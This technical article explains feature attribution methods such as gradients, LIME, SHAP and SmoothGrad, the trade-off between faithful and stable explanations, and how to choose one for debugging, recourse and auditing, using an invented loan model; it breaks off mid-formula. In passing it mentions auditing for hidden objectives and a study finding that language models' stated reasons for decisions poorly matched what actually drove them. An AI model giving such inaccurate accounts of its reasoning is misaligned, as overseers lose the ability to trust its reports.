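# Choosing stable or faithful feature attributions for debugging, recourse and safety auditing

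## What feature attributions are, and what makes one faithful or stable

A feature attribution gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, the attribution might give a large negative score to the applicant's debts and a small one to the length of her credit history. People compute attributions because a neural network, or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, has too many parameters for anyone to see from them why one applicant scored lower than another. Developers use attributions to find faults in a model, auditors use them to check what it relies on, and lenders use them to write the reasons they give rejected applicants.

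People who rely on an attribution generally want it to be faithful and stable. Faithfulness is how accurately the attribution describes the model's behaviour. Stability means that the attribution does not change when nothing relevant has changed. The two can conflict, and papers use the terms inconsistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the formulas in use and found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability or even fidelity.

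A small invented loan model makes the differences visible. It has two features, income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and it computes

$$f = \text{income} \times \bigl(3 - \min(\text{debt},\, 2)\bigr).$$

More debt lowers the score until the debt reaches 20,000 dollars, and debt beyond that has no further effect. The lender approves anyone who scores 7 or more. One applicant earns 40,000 dollars and owes 30,000. Her score is 4 × (3 − 2) = 4, so the lender refuses her.

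### How four common methods produce their scores

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at a given input. For the refused applicant, the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for debt, because she is already past the point where further debt counts. In image classification, computing the gradient for every pixel produces a heat map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, call this a sensitivity map and describe a known weakness: an important feature can "saturate" the model, so that it has a strong effect overall but almost no slope locally, as with the applicant's debt.

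*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME generates many altered versions of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and records the model's output for each. It weights each version less the further it is from the original, then fits a simple linear model to the weighted results, usually with a cap on the number of features. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. They depend a good deal on how fast the weights shrink with distance. If LIME varied the applicant's income and debt only slightly, it would cover only the flat region and give debt a coefficient near zero. A wider neighbourhood would include people who owe less than 20,000 dollars, and debt would get a negative coefficient.

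SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to model outputs. The method starts from a reference input, meaning the input or set of inputs with which it compares the explained one, and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the output moves at each switch. Because the size of each move can depend on which features have already switched, SHAP averages over every possible order. Suppose the reference is a person who earns 60,000 dollars and owes 10,000, with a score of 12. If income switches first, the score falls from 12 to 8, and debt then takes it from 8 to 4. If debt switches first, the score falls from 12 to 6, and income takes it from 6 to 4. Income therefore receives the average of −4 and −2, which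 is −3, and debt the average of −4 and −6, which is −5. The two add up to −8, the whole gap between the applicant and the reference. In general the score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest come from the reference. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* switch before *i*.

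Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions, including that the scores sum to the output. Their theorem does not specify the reference, and the choice of reference can determine the result. If the comparison person owed 20,000 dollars instead of 10,000, the same formula would give the applicant's debt a score of 0 and her income −2. Calculating SHAP values exactly requires covering every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so most general-purpose software estimates the values from random samples.

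SmoothGrad starts from the gradient and averages it. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the input many times, compute the gradient at each noisy copy, and take the mean:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smoothing averages attributions over slightly altered copies of an input, and it works with more than one attribution method. In experiments on photographs, adding noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than about 50 copies made little further difference.

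### Measuring faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model. Any shorter explanation captures some of the model's behaviour and leaves out the rest, so a measure of faithfulness has to specify which behaviour counts. One option is the local slope. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, use gradient matching, which adds up the squared distance between the explanation *E* and the true gradient over all inputs:

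$$\mathcal L_{\text{grad}}(E)=\int \lVert E(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2\,dx .$$

Another option is the effect of larger changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the expected squared gap between the change in output that the explanation predicts and the change that actually occurs:

$$\text{INFD}(E,x)=\mathbb E_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}E(x)-[\,f(x)-f(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

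Here *I* is an alteration drawn from a distribution the evaluator chooses, and *x* − *I* is the altered input. Lower values are better on both measures.

The table compares three explanations of the loan model's refusal to show how far they can disagree, all in score points per 10,000 dollars. The first is the gradient. The second replaces one feature at a time with its reference value (60,000 dollars of income, 10,000 of debt) and divides the change in score by the change in the feature. The third is the SHAP attribution, divided in the same way.

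| Explanation | Income | Debt | Squared distance from the gradient | Infidelity, one feature replaced | Infidelity, both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 36 |
| One at a time | 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| SHAP | 1.5 | −2.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 0 |

Each explanation in the table is perfect on one measure and imperfect on the other two. The gradient gives the slope exactly, but its zero for debt doesn't mean that debt played no part in the refusal, since the same applicant with 10,000 dollars of debt would score 8 and get the loan. SHAP accounts exactly for the whole difference in score between the applicant and the reference person, but it overstates the effect of changing either feature alone.

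Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. The gradient has the lowest infidelity of any explanation when the alterations are vanishingly small steps in single features, and the Shapley value has the lowest when they switch off random groups of features with a particular weighting. A method can therefore score well just because the evaluator picked the test it optimises. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes an extreme case, in which some methods are built so that they always pass a test of whether the scores add up to the difference in output.

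The disagreement extends to measures that use only the features an explanation ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) built a model with four yes-or-no features and scored three attributions of an output of 20. The attribution with zero infidelity came last on both other measures. Keeping only its top two features lowered the output by 19 points, compared with 13 for the best of the three, and removing them lowered it by 14 points, compared with 19 for the best. For every pair of measures, they found two attributions that the measures ranked in opposite orders. They conclude that no measure is correct in itself, because the same list of scores can be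 read as different claims about the model.

This does not make the measures arbitrary, since in one test infidelity predicted how well people could use an explanation when its alterations matched the question they had to answer. Yeh and colleagues trained two image classifiers to tell birds from frogs, one relying on the picture and the other on a caption beside it, and asked 16 people to work out from explanations which half each model used. People were right 88 per cent of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity. With gradients, SmoothGrad and a related method called integrated gradients, they were right between 47 and 53 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. The test was small, and it favoured the explanation that minimised infidelity because the alterations used for it blanked out exactly the two halves in question.

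### Measuring stability

Stability, too, depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. Input stability means that similar inputs with the same prediction receive similar attributions; many papers call this robustness. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it with a local Lipschitz ratio, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, within a small distance *r*:

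$$\hat L(x)=\max_{0<\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}.$$

Two people both earn 40,000 dollars, but one has debts of 19,900 dollars and the other 20,100. Their scores are 4.04 and 4.00, and the lender refuses both. The gradient for debt is −4 for the first person and 0 for the second, so the explanation changes by about 4 units while the input changes by 0.02, a ratio of 200. For SHAP, with the same reference person as before, the ratio is about 2.5. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola stress that no single value is ideal, and they use the ratio only to compare methods. In their most striking case, a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog shifted the classifier's confidence from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

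An explanation method has rerun stability if running it again on the same model and input gives the same attribution. A plain gradient has this property because its calculation involves no randomness, but methods that use random sampling may give different attributions each time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on German credit data that refused a loan with high confidence. One SHAP run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, which changed only the random sample, ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

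Comparisons of this sort need a measure for ranked lists, because most readers see only the first few entries. The usual one is top-*k* overlap. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) counts the features that two top-*k* lists share. Hwang and colleagues work from the Jaccard version, which divides the shared features by all the features that appear in either list:

$$J_k=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}.$$

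Identical lists score 1. The two credit explanations share no features, so they score 0. Two top-three lists that share two features score 2/4, or 0.5. Hwang and colleagues found that ordinary distance between the score vectors can understate the problem, because small numerical changes can reorder the top features.

Retraining stability means that an equally accurate model, trained again on the same data, gives the same attribution. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) reports SHAP rankings for models trained repeatedly from different random seeds. The top five features of retrained versions had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree ensemble and 0.38 for a neural network, so two versions of the network shared fewer than three of their top five on average. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that among 50 models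 trained on the same data and compared on the same test set, 23 per cent of feature pairs had an unstable order, and it links such reversals to correlated features. Low retraining stability is not necessarily a fault in the explanation, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and faithful attributions should then differ.

### From a constant explanation to an exact one

An attribution can easily be perfectly stable while carrying no information about the model. A lender could send every refused applicant the same list, with income at 1 and debt at −1, whatever the model had computed. The Lipschitz ratio would be 0, and the list would stay the same after a rerun or a switch to a new model, even one that ignored debt. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation like this is optimal for any measure of stability taken alone.

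In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) ran standard tests on Fake-CAM, a near-constant map that marks one corner of every image as unimportant and everything else as important. It got a perfect Lipschitz score for stability. It did worst of the nine methods compared when pixels were blacked out in order of their supposed importance. Yet it came first on another common test of faithfulness, which masks the pixels that a map marks as unimportant and checks whether the prediction survives. Fake-CAM did well on this test because it marks so few pixels as unimportant that masking them changes almost nothing.

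The exact gradient of a jagged function is at the other extreme. It matches the model's slope everywhere, so it changes from point to point as the slope does. Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivative for a single pixel along a path between two images that look the same to a person, and found that it fluctuated sharply even though the model classified every image on the path correctly. They suspected that much of this variation was meaningless, but acknowledged that noisy maps might be faithful descriptions of what the network does. The Lipschitz ratio cannot show which is true. Xu-Darme and colleagues argue that it scores a correct explanation of an unstable model worse than a less correct one that varies less. They propose using the explanations of two neighbouring inputs to predict the model's output at the midpoint between them, then comparing the predictions. On that measure, Fake-CAM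 falls from first place to last.

Smoothing lies between these extremes. With noise of 5,000 dollars on income and debt, SmoothGrad would give both people near the 20,000-dollar mark a debt score of about −2, and the Lipschitz ratio between them would fall from 200 to about 3. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives an upper limit on this ratio for SmoothGrad, which falls as the noise increases. Whether −2 is a better description than −4 or 0 depends on the measure. It isn't the true slope for either person, but it may more accurately predict the effect of a larger change in debt. On images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad cut the sensitivity of gradient explanations from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Modest smoothing can therefore improve both stability and faithfulness, although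 smoothing can also reduce faithfulness.

For a linear model, faithfulness and stability do not conflict. If the lender's score were 2 × income − 3 × debt, the gradient would be 2 for income and −3 for debt for every applicant, and it would predict the effect of any change exactly. Tadesse and colleagues note that only functions with a constant gradient allow an explanation to be fully faithful, fully robust and simple while giving similar features similar scores. The choice of method still matters a little, because SHAP multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the average, so its scores vary between applicants.

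### Who reads the explanation

Lenders rarely use models that simple. For more complex models, which property to put first depends on what the explanation is for. In debugging, a developer wants to know why the model made an error. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an explanation for this purpose should include the artefacts and noise that the model responds to, even if they look erratic. In auditing, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for reliance on a forbidden feature such as race, or for a hidden objective, meaning a goal that a model learned in training and does not disclose.

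Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing things within their power. A refused applicant may spend months paying off a debt because an explanation listed it first. Subhash and colleagues argue that such a list should contain no false positives, meaning that if the person acts on a listed feature, the output should change. When the law requires reasons for a refusal, a regulator may examine them as well as the applicant. In the United States, a lender must send the people it refuses an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring those reasons to be accurate about the factors that the model actually scored.

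## Finding out why an attribution is unstable

An attribution may vary because the explanation method uses random samples, because another training run would have produced a different model, or because the model responds differently to nearly identical inputs. More computation removes sampling noise, but it doesn't remove differences between trained models. And if a model's behaviour changes sharply between similar inputs, a faithful attribution may have to change sharply too. Three tests can distinguish these causes, and it makes sense to run them before trading any faithfulness for stability.

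| Test | What stays fixed | What varies | What a changed attribution indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the explainer | Model and input | The explainer's random samples | Sampling error |
| Retrain the model | Data, input and the explainer's random samples | The training run | Models that reach similar accuracy in different ways |
| Change the input slightly | Model and prediction | The input | A model whose slope varies, or too strict a measure of similarity |

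Rerunning comes first because sampling noise affects the other two tests. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* compared the attribution for each test input with those for ten close neighbours, using SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME with increasing numbers of random samples per attribution. The largest distance between an input's attribution and those of its neighbours shrank towards zero on all three datasets, and for SmoothGrad it levelled off at about 200 samples. Someone who used only a handful of samples would have attributed differences to the model that came from the explainer.

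### Rerunning the explainer

Hwang and colleagues varied two random seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator, in their study of SHAP. One seed controlled model training and selection. The other determined which 100 training rows SHAP used as its reference input, a sample size common in SHAP's own tutorials. To measure rerun stability, they kept the trained model fixed and explained each prediction five times with different reference rows, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare. To measure retraining stability, they kept the reference rows fixed and varied the training seed.

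Hwang and colleagues ran this protocol on four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people from a US census survey) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). The models ranged from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They compared the runs using three metrics: the ordinary distance between score vectors, the Jaccard overlap of the top three features, and rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings but gives the top places more weight. Because a distance of 0.4 is hard to interpret by itself, they compared each metric with the disagreement between randomly generated attributions or rankings. For the top three features, any change in which features were included exceeded that benchmark.

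By ordinary distance, the reruns looked stable, with the share of pairs above the benchmark rounding to zero, but the rankings were much less stable. For the FT-Transformer, the top three features differed in 28 per cent of comparisons on German Credit, 30 per cent on Diabetes, 24 per cent on ACS Income and 49 per cent on Give Me Some Credit. Some of these differences were only the third and fourth features swapping places. The most important feature differed in only 4.4 per cent of comparisons on German Credit and 5.9 per cent on Diabetes, but in 42.9 per cent on Give Me Some Credit, where the five runs did not all rank the same feature first for about two thirds of borrowers. A lender that copied SHAP rankings into its refusal notices would give many of these borrowers a reason that depended on the random seed.

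Instability also varies between individuals, and it can occur even when the model's prediction is confident. For the German Credit applicant whose two explanations shared no features, the model put the probability of a bad risk at 0.94. Over five runs, the feature "number of existing credits" ranked anywhere from second to eleventh for this applicant. No feature ranked in the top three in four or more of them, whereas the median applicant in the dataset had three features that did. An average over the dataset can miss people whose explanations are unusable, so the test has to cover everyone who will receive an explanation.

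Sampling more cures this kind of instability at no cost in faithfulness. Let φ be the SHAP attribution with the whole training set as reference, and let two runs each estimate it from their own random sample of *n* rows. SHAP averages the model's outputs over the reference rows, so the errors of random samples cancel out on average, and their size falls as *n* grows. Roughly,

$$\mathbb E\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \mathbb E\lVert\hat\phi-\hat\phi'\rVert^2=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n},$$

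where σ² is the variance from a single reference row. The first quantity is the error of one run and the second is the disagreement between two. They shrink together, so whatever makes the runs agree also brings them closer to the attribution they are estimating. Sixteen times as many rows should cut the typical error to a quarter. When Hwang and colleagues raised the sample on Give Me Some Credit from 100 rows to 1,600, the share of comparisons with different top-three features fell from 49 to 19 per cent. With all 313 training rows of the Diabetes data, it rounded to zero.

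On German Credit, 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons for the neural networks still differed after most methods had used every training row. The dataset's 16 features form 65,536 subsets, and the software sampled at most 1,024 of them. The explainer seed did not fully control this second source of randomness, so the study does not show exactly how much each source contributed, but the natural remedy is to sample more subsets as well. The order of two features can also be unstable when their scores are almost equal. If the true values are 0.050 and 0.049, the order will keep changing until the error is well below 0.001, and it is more honest to report a tie. More sampling also takes time. One run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, even with 100 reference rows.

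The K-means algorithm can summarise the training data by grouping similar rows into clusters, whose centres then serve as reference inputs. The centres hardly vary between runs, so the attributions hardly vary either. But these attributions are further from the attribution that uses the full training set. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance was roughly three to eight times as large as with random rows. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 89 per cent of cases with K-means and 6 per cent with random rows.

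Using K-means cluster centres in place of the full data changes the comparison group, and therefore what SHAP calculates, just as a change of comparison group moved the loan applicant's debt score from −5 to 0. Hwang and colleagues reasonably call the K-means result a different target rather than an error. But someone who wanted a comparison with the lender's actual applicants still has the wrong answer, and rerunning the method will never reveal it. Computing the full-data attribution once for a few cases and comparing the shortcut with it will catch the problem.

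### Retraining the model

Once the reruns agree, the next step is to retrain the model with a new seed and explain it using the same reference rows. The retrained versions should have similar accuracy, since a less accurate model can be expected to give different attributions. In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, retraining generally changed the attributions more than resampling did on the two small datasets, while resampling changed them more on the two large ones. A likely reason is that training on only a few hundred records can more easily produce different models. A team with little data could therefore greatly increase its sampling and still not remove most of the instability.

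Changes in attributions after retraining may reflect real differences between the models. For example, if applicants with large debts also tend to have many open credit lines, one training run may produce a model that relies on debts and another an equally accurate model that relies on credit lines. Averaging the attributions of many retrained models gives a more stable result, but the average describes what training on this data tends to produce rather than the particular model that refused the applicant.

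### Changing the input while the prediction holds

The last test alters the input slightly and compares the attributions before and after. It needs to exclude alterations that change the model's prediction. If the model classifies a picture as a cat before the alteration and as a dog after it, the two attributions explain different predictions, so there is no reason for them to match.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, applied this filter to about 70,000 photographs and four image classifiers. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it, and discarded every pair in which the model's top prediction changed. The filter removed most of the data. On average, 0.1 per cent of pairs passed it after the shift, about 1 per cent after brightening or compression, 31 per cent after rotation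 and 35 per cent after added noise. These rates may be unreliable, because the averages by type of alteration imply an overall rate of about 13 per cent and the averages by dataset imply about 35 per cent, although both should cover the same experiments. At either overall rate, a stability test without the filter would mostly have compared explanations of different predictions.

Among the pairs that remained, the most stable method was Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. On ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, it scored 0.72, averaged over three similarity measures. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input, scored 0.46, and LIME scored 0.33. The methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute Grad-CAM's lead to its coarse map, which has only 7 by 7 cells in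 the convolutional networks, so that small changes in the image average out within a cell. They also stress that their benchmark does not measure faithfulness.

A low score on such a test may reflect the measure of similarity. When an image rotates, a correct heat map should rotate with it, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts that movement as instability. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found the same problem on a smaller scale: the usual top-*k* overlap counts a highlighted pixel that has moved by one position as a complete miss. On two datasets of small greyscale images, the overlap after an attack on the explanation was near 40 per cent, but it exceeded 90 per cent when they accepted a match within one pixel. This remedy has no equivalent for tabular data, because features such as income and debt are not adjacent the way pixels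 are.

The filter may also be too weak. It checks only that the top prediction is the same, so it can keep a pair even when the model's confidence falls a long way. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticises tests that ignore differences in the model's outputs, because they mix the model's vulnerability to attacks with that of the attribution. But even a strict filter on outputs would keep the two borrowers on either side of the 20,000-dollar mark, because their scores are almost equal. Their gradients for debt differ sharply, and both are correct. If an attribution still varies after filtering, you can find out whether the model is responsible by changing the feature at both inputs and recording what happens to the output.

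For gradients, mathematics limits how much variation the model can cause. Kamath and colleagues cite a bound for two inputs *x* and *y* no more than a small distance δ apart:

$$\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\rVert\;\lesssim\;\delta\,\lambda_{\max}(H_x),$$

where *H* is the matrix of the model's second derivatives and λ is its largest eigenvalue, a measure of how sharply the model curves. In a region where the model is nearly straight, neighbouring gradients must be nearly equal. Large differences between them mean that the model bends sharply there, and in that case more sampling will not help.

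### What smoothing costs when the model is jagged

A function of a single feature is enough to show the conflict. Take

$$f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x),\qquad f'(x)=1+5\cos(50x).$$

The output rises steadily with *x*, apart from a small added ripple that repeats every 0.126 units. The ripple changes the output by at most 0.1, but it makes the gradient vary between −4 and 6. Two inputs only 0.063 apart can have those two extreme gradients, so according to their attributions, *x* would lower the output at one input and raise it at the other.

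SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple's share of the gradient by exp(−50²σ²/2). For σ = 0.05, this factor is about 0.044, which narrows the gradient's range to between 0.78 and 1.22. At *x* = 0.063, the exact gradient is −4 and the smoothed gradient is 0.78. The table compares what the two gradients predict when *x* increases from that point.

| Increase in *x* | Actual change in output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from the smoothed value |
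|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.020 | −0.020 | +0.004 |
| 0.5 | +0.513 | −2.000 | +0.390 |

The gradient gets the small step almost exactly right but has the wrong sign for the large one, while the smoothed value has the right sign only for the large step. The output falls for any increase smaller than about 0.052 and rises for any larger one. Which attribution is faithful therefore depends on the size of the step. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance for error, and requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. If the training data contained *x* only in steps of 0.5, a claim about steps of 0.005 would fail that last requirement, however accurately it described the ripple.

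Tan and Tian (2023) proved in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so the explanations of a robust model are already robust. They also considered combining a non-robust model with a kernel, a weighting function that averages the model over a neighbourhood of each input. Explanations of the combined model are strictly more robust, but they may be less faithful to the original model.

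The ripple shows why both results are plausible. Averaging the gradient of a function over noise gives exactly the gradient of the averaged function, which in this case is

$$\tilde f(x)=x+0.0044\sin(50x).$$

SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient of a model with a much smaller ripple. That model's plain gradient lies between 0.78 and 1.22, so these values would be accurate if a company deployed the smoother model, but not if it deployed the original.

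Tan and Tian's argument does not depend on the type of model, but they prove the trade-off only for SmoothGrad. For other methods the support is experimental, from tests of six explanation methods on four network architectures. They also conclude only that smoothing may reduce faithfulness, so in some cases it could improve both stability and faithfulness. "Free" refers only to the explanation. A robust model may be less accurate than the one it replaces, or cost more to train.

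Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) later measured how much faithfulness is lost to smoothing, in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They treat a smoothing method as replacing the model with a smoother surrogate. Their explanation gap applies the gradient-matching measure of faithfulness to the surrogate's gradient. For the ripple, the gap averages 11.4 per unit of *x*, and for a plain gradient it is zero by definition. Surrogates are usually implicit, so they estimate the gap from how much fine detail the method removes from the heat map or adds to it.

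One experiment compared networks that differed only in whether they used ReLU units or a rounded version of them. A ReLU unit passes on positive signals unchanged and blocks negative ones, so the network's slope jumps wherever a unit switches on. SmoothGrad's estimated gap was 0.104 for the ReLU network and 0.005 for the rounded one, in the same arbitrary units. Most of the difference arose because the rounded network's plain gradient already had about half as much fine detail, leaving little for SmoothGrad to remove. This supports Tan and Tian's result that attributions can be made stable with little loss of faithfulness when the model is smooth.

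On two standard networks trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the largest gap of the methods tested. It also ranked first for stability in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's benchmark, so choosing an explainer by its stability score could mean choosing the one that departs furthest from the model's gradient. However, the estimate is crude because it measures how much detail a map contains but not where the detail is, so two maps that highlight different objects could have a gap of zero. Grad-CAM also does not try to reproduce the gradient of every pixel, and a large gap does not show that it picks out the wrong region.

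It is less certain that developers can make a large model robust enough to benefit. Subhash and colleagues conclude from the literature that more robust models have more robust explanations. They describe adversarial training, in which the training data includes inputs altered to mislead the model, as a common way to improve both. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had more robust attributions on small datasets but not on larger ones. Developers can also train the model directly for stable attributions, as in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2022), or optimise the explanation for a chosen balance of properties, as Tadesse and colleagues do.

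### Whether stability is evidence of faithfulness

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that stability and faithfulness diverge. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, they argue that robust and reproducible explanations should lead to faithful ones. If an explanation changes with every small disturbance, many incompatible explanations fit the same behaviour and nobody can tell which is right. An explanation that holds up when the data and method change is more likely to describe something the model does. Their position paper offers no new experiment on this point.

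Lee and colleagues also call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, and they describe a case that shows why. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article, and researchers find a neuron that causes it. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or detecting men, which would not. Both explanations fit every example that resembles the training data, so the researchers need inputs that separate the two, such as a man who is not a doctor.

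There is a stronger mathematical argument on their side, which comes from Yeh and colleagues. They derived a formula for the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity, given the alterations that the evaluator cares about. If those alterations are Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every feature, integration by parts reduces the formula to

$$E^{*}(x)=\mathbb E_{I}\bigl[\nabla f(x-I)\bigr],\qquad I\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

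which is SmoothGrad with noise of the same size. For changes of that size, then, smoothing takes nothing away from faithfulness, and the plain gradient is the less faithful of the two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* draws the same conclusion, that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed.

The argument fails when the noise does not match the changes of interest. At the point where the ripple's gradient is −4, the best score is 0.78 for steps of typical size 0.05, but about −3.85 for steps of 0.005. Smoothing with noise of 0.05 would therefore give the wrong sign for the smaller steps. Yeh and colleagues saw the same pattern in an experiment, where infidelity first fell and then rose as they widened the smoothing.

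Gan, Ji and colleagues found something similar with a different kind of smoothing in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022). Their method explains many noisy copies of an image and averages the scores close to the median to limit the effect of extreme values. It only slightly affected faithfulness at the original image, but clearly raised faithfulness when they added noise to the evaluation images. Their "robust faithfulness" concerns how the model behaves around an image, and smoothing is better suited to describing that than the model's behavior on the image itself.

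How much stability proves therefore depends on which test the attribution passed. For reruns, Lee and colleagues are right that instability is a sign of error. The model, the input and the intended attribution are all fixed, so if two runs differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the distance between them. Agreement between reruns is weaker evidence, because K-means produces agreement on the wrong answer. Between retrained models, disagreement is not evidence about faithfulness until someone has checked that the models behave alike. Between neighbouring inputs, Tan and Tian's warning applies when the model's behaviour differs at the scale the explanation is about, and Yeh and colleagues' result applies when the differences are finer than that.

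A team can find out which situation it is in using only the model's outputs and a set of attributions smoothed by different amounts, including one with no smoothing. It first fixes the size of change that the explanation should describe, such as a $5,000 reduction in debt. It then makes changes of that size to a sample of real cases, records how the output moves, and calculates the infidelity of each attribution. If the attribution with the lowest infidelity is smoothed enough to be stable, the team can have both stability and faithfulness. If even slight smoothing raises infidelity, the two conflict for that model and that size of change.

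## Deriving the needed property from the decision the explanation serves

The size of change an explanation should describe depends on what someone will do with the explanation, not on anything in the model. It therefore makes sense to start by naming the decision, then write down the claim about the model that it relies on, and fix the size and kind of input change that the claim covers. The last step is to compare the harm of missing a real cause with the harm of naming a false one.

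In the invented loan model, the refused applicant owes 30,000 dollars, but only the first 20,000 affects her score. Three people who ask about her debt could each need a different claim about it.

| Decision | Claim about the model | Input change | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant decides whether to pay off 20,000 dollars | Doing so would get her the loan | Her debt falls to 10,000 dollars | Her score rises from 4 to 8, above the pass mark of 7 |
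| A developer decides whether to look for a bug, because a new 1,000-dollar debt left her score unchanged | Small changes in her debt have no effect | Her debt rises by 1,000 dollars | Her score stays at 4 |
| An auditor decides whether to report that the model uses debt | Debt affects at least one applicant's score | Any plausible debt, for every applicant | Scores fall as debt rises to 20,000 dollars |

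The gradient's score of zero for her debt is the right answer for the developer, but it would mislead the applicant and the auditor.

The claim also has to specify what replaces the original value. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) examined the features that language models cite as reasons for their decisions. It gave each feature a necessity score based on how often changing the feature changed the decision. In a prompt-monitoring task, the feature that the models ranked first scored 0.706 when a contrasting value replaced it, but 0.311 when the new value preserved most of the original information. The features ranked second and third scored 0.331 and 0.307 under such replacements, so the models' ranking carried almost no information about their effects.

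The costs of the two errors determine how much evidence a feature needs before it goes on the list. Suppose that a feature has probability *p* of being a real cause, meaning that the change in question would move the output. Listing it has the lower expected cost when

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{missed}}}.$$

An auditor who considers a missed forbidden feature 19 times as bad as a false alarm should follow up any feature with more than a 5 per cent chance of being a cause. An applicant who considers a wasted year four times as bad as an overlooked option should require more than an 80 per cent chance before acting on a feature. A team can estimate this chance, *p*, by ablation, which means removing or replacing a feature. The team groups features with similar attributions across a sample of cases and counts how often ablating a feature in each group changes the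 output.

These thresholds favour different properties. The auditor needs attributions that preserve small and local effects, which smoothing can erase. If a feature raises scores in one region and lowers them in another, its average effect across both may be close to zero. The applicant can do without weak candidates, so she benefits from a list that leaves out features whose rank depends on the random seed or on trivial changes to her data. The remaining features must still pass a faithfulness test for the change she is considering.

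### Turning the claim into a test

Shanklin and colleagues provide a general form for such tests. A test first draws comparisons, each of which pairs the original input with an altered one. It then assesses how well the model's scores for the two inputs fit the claim, and finally it combines the assessments into one number. For an explanation *e* of the score *s* at input *x*,

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal A_{\,\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr],$$

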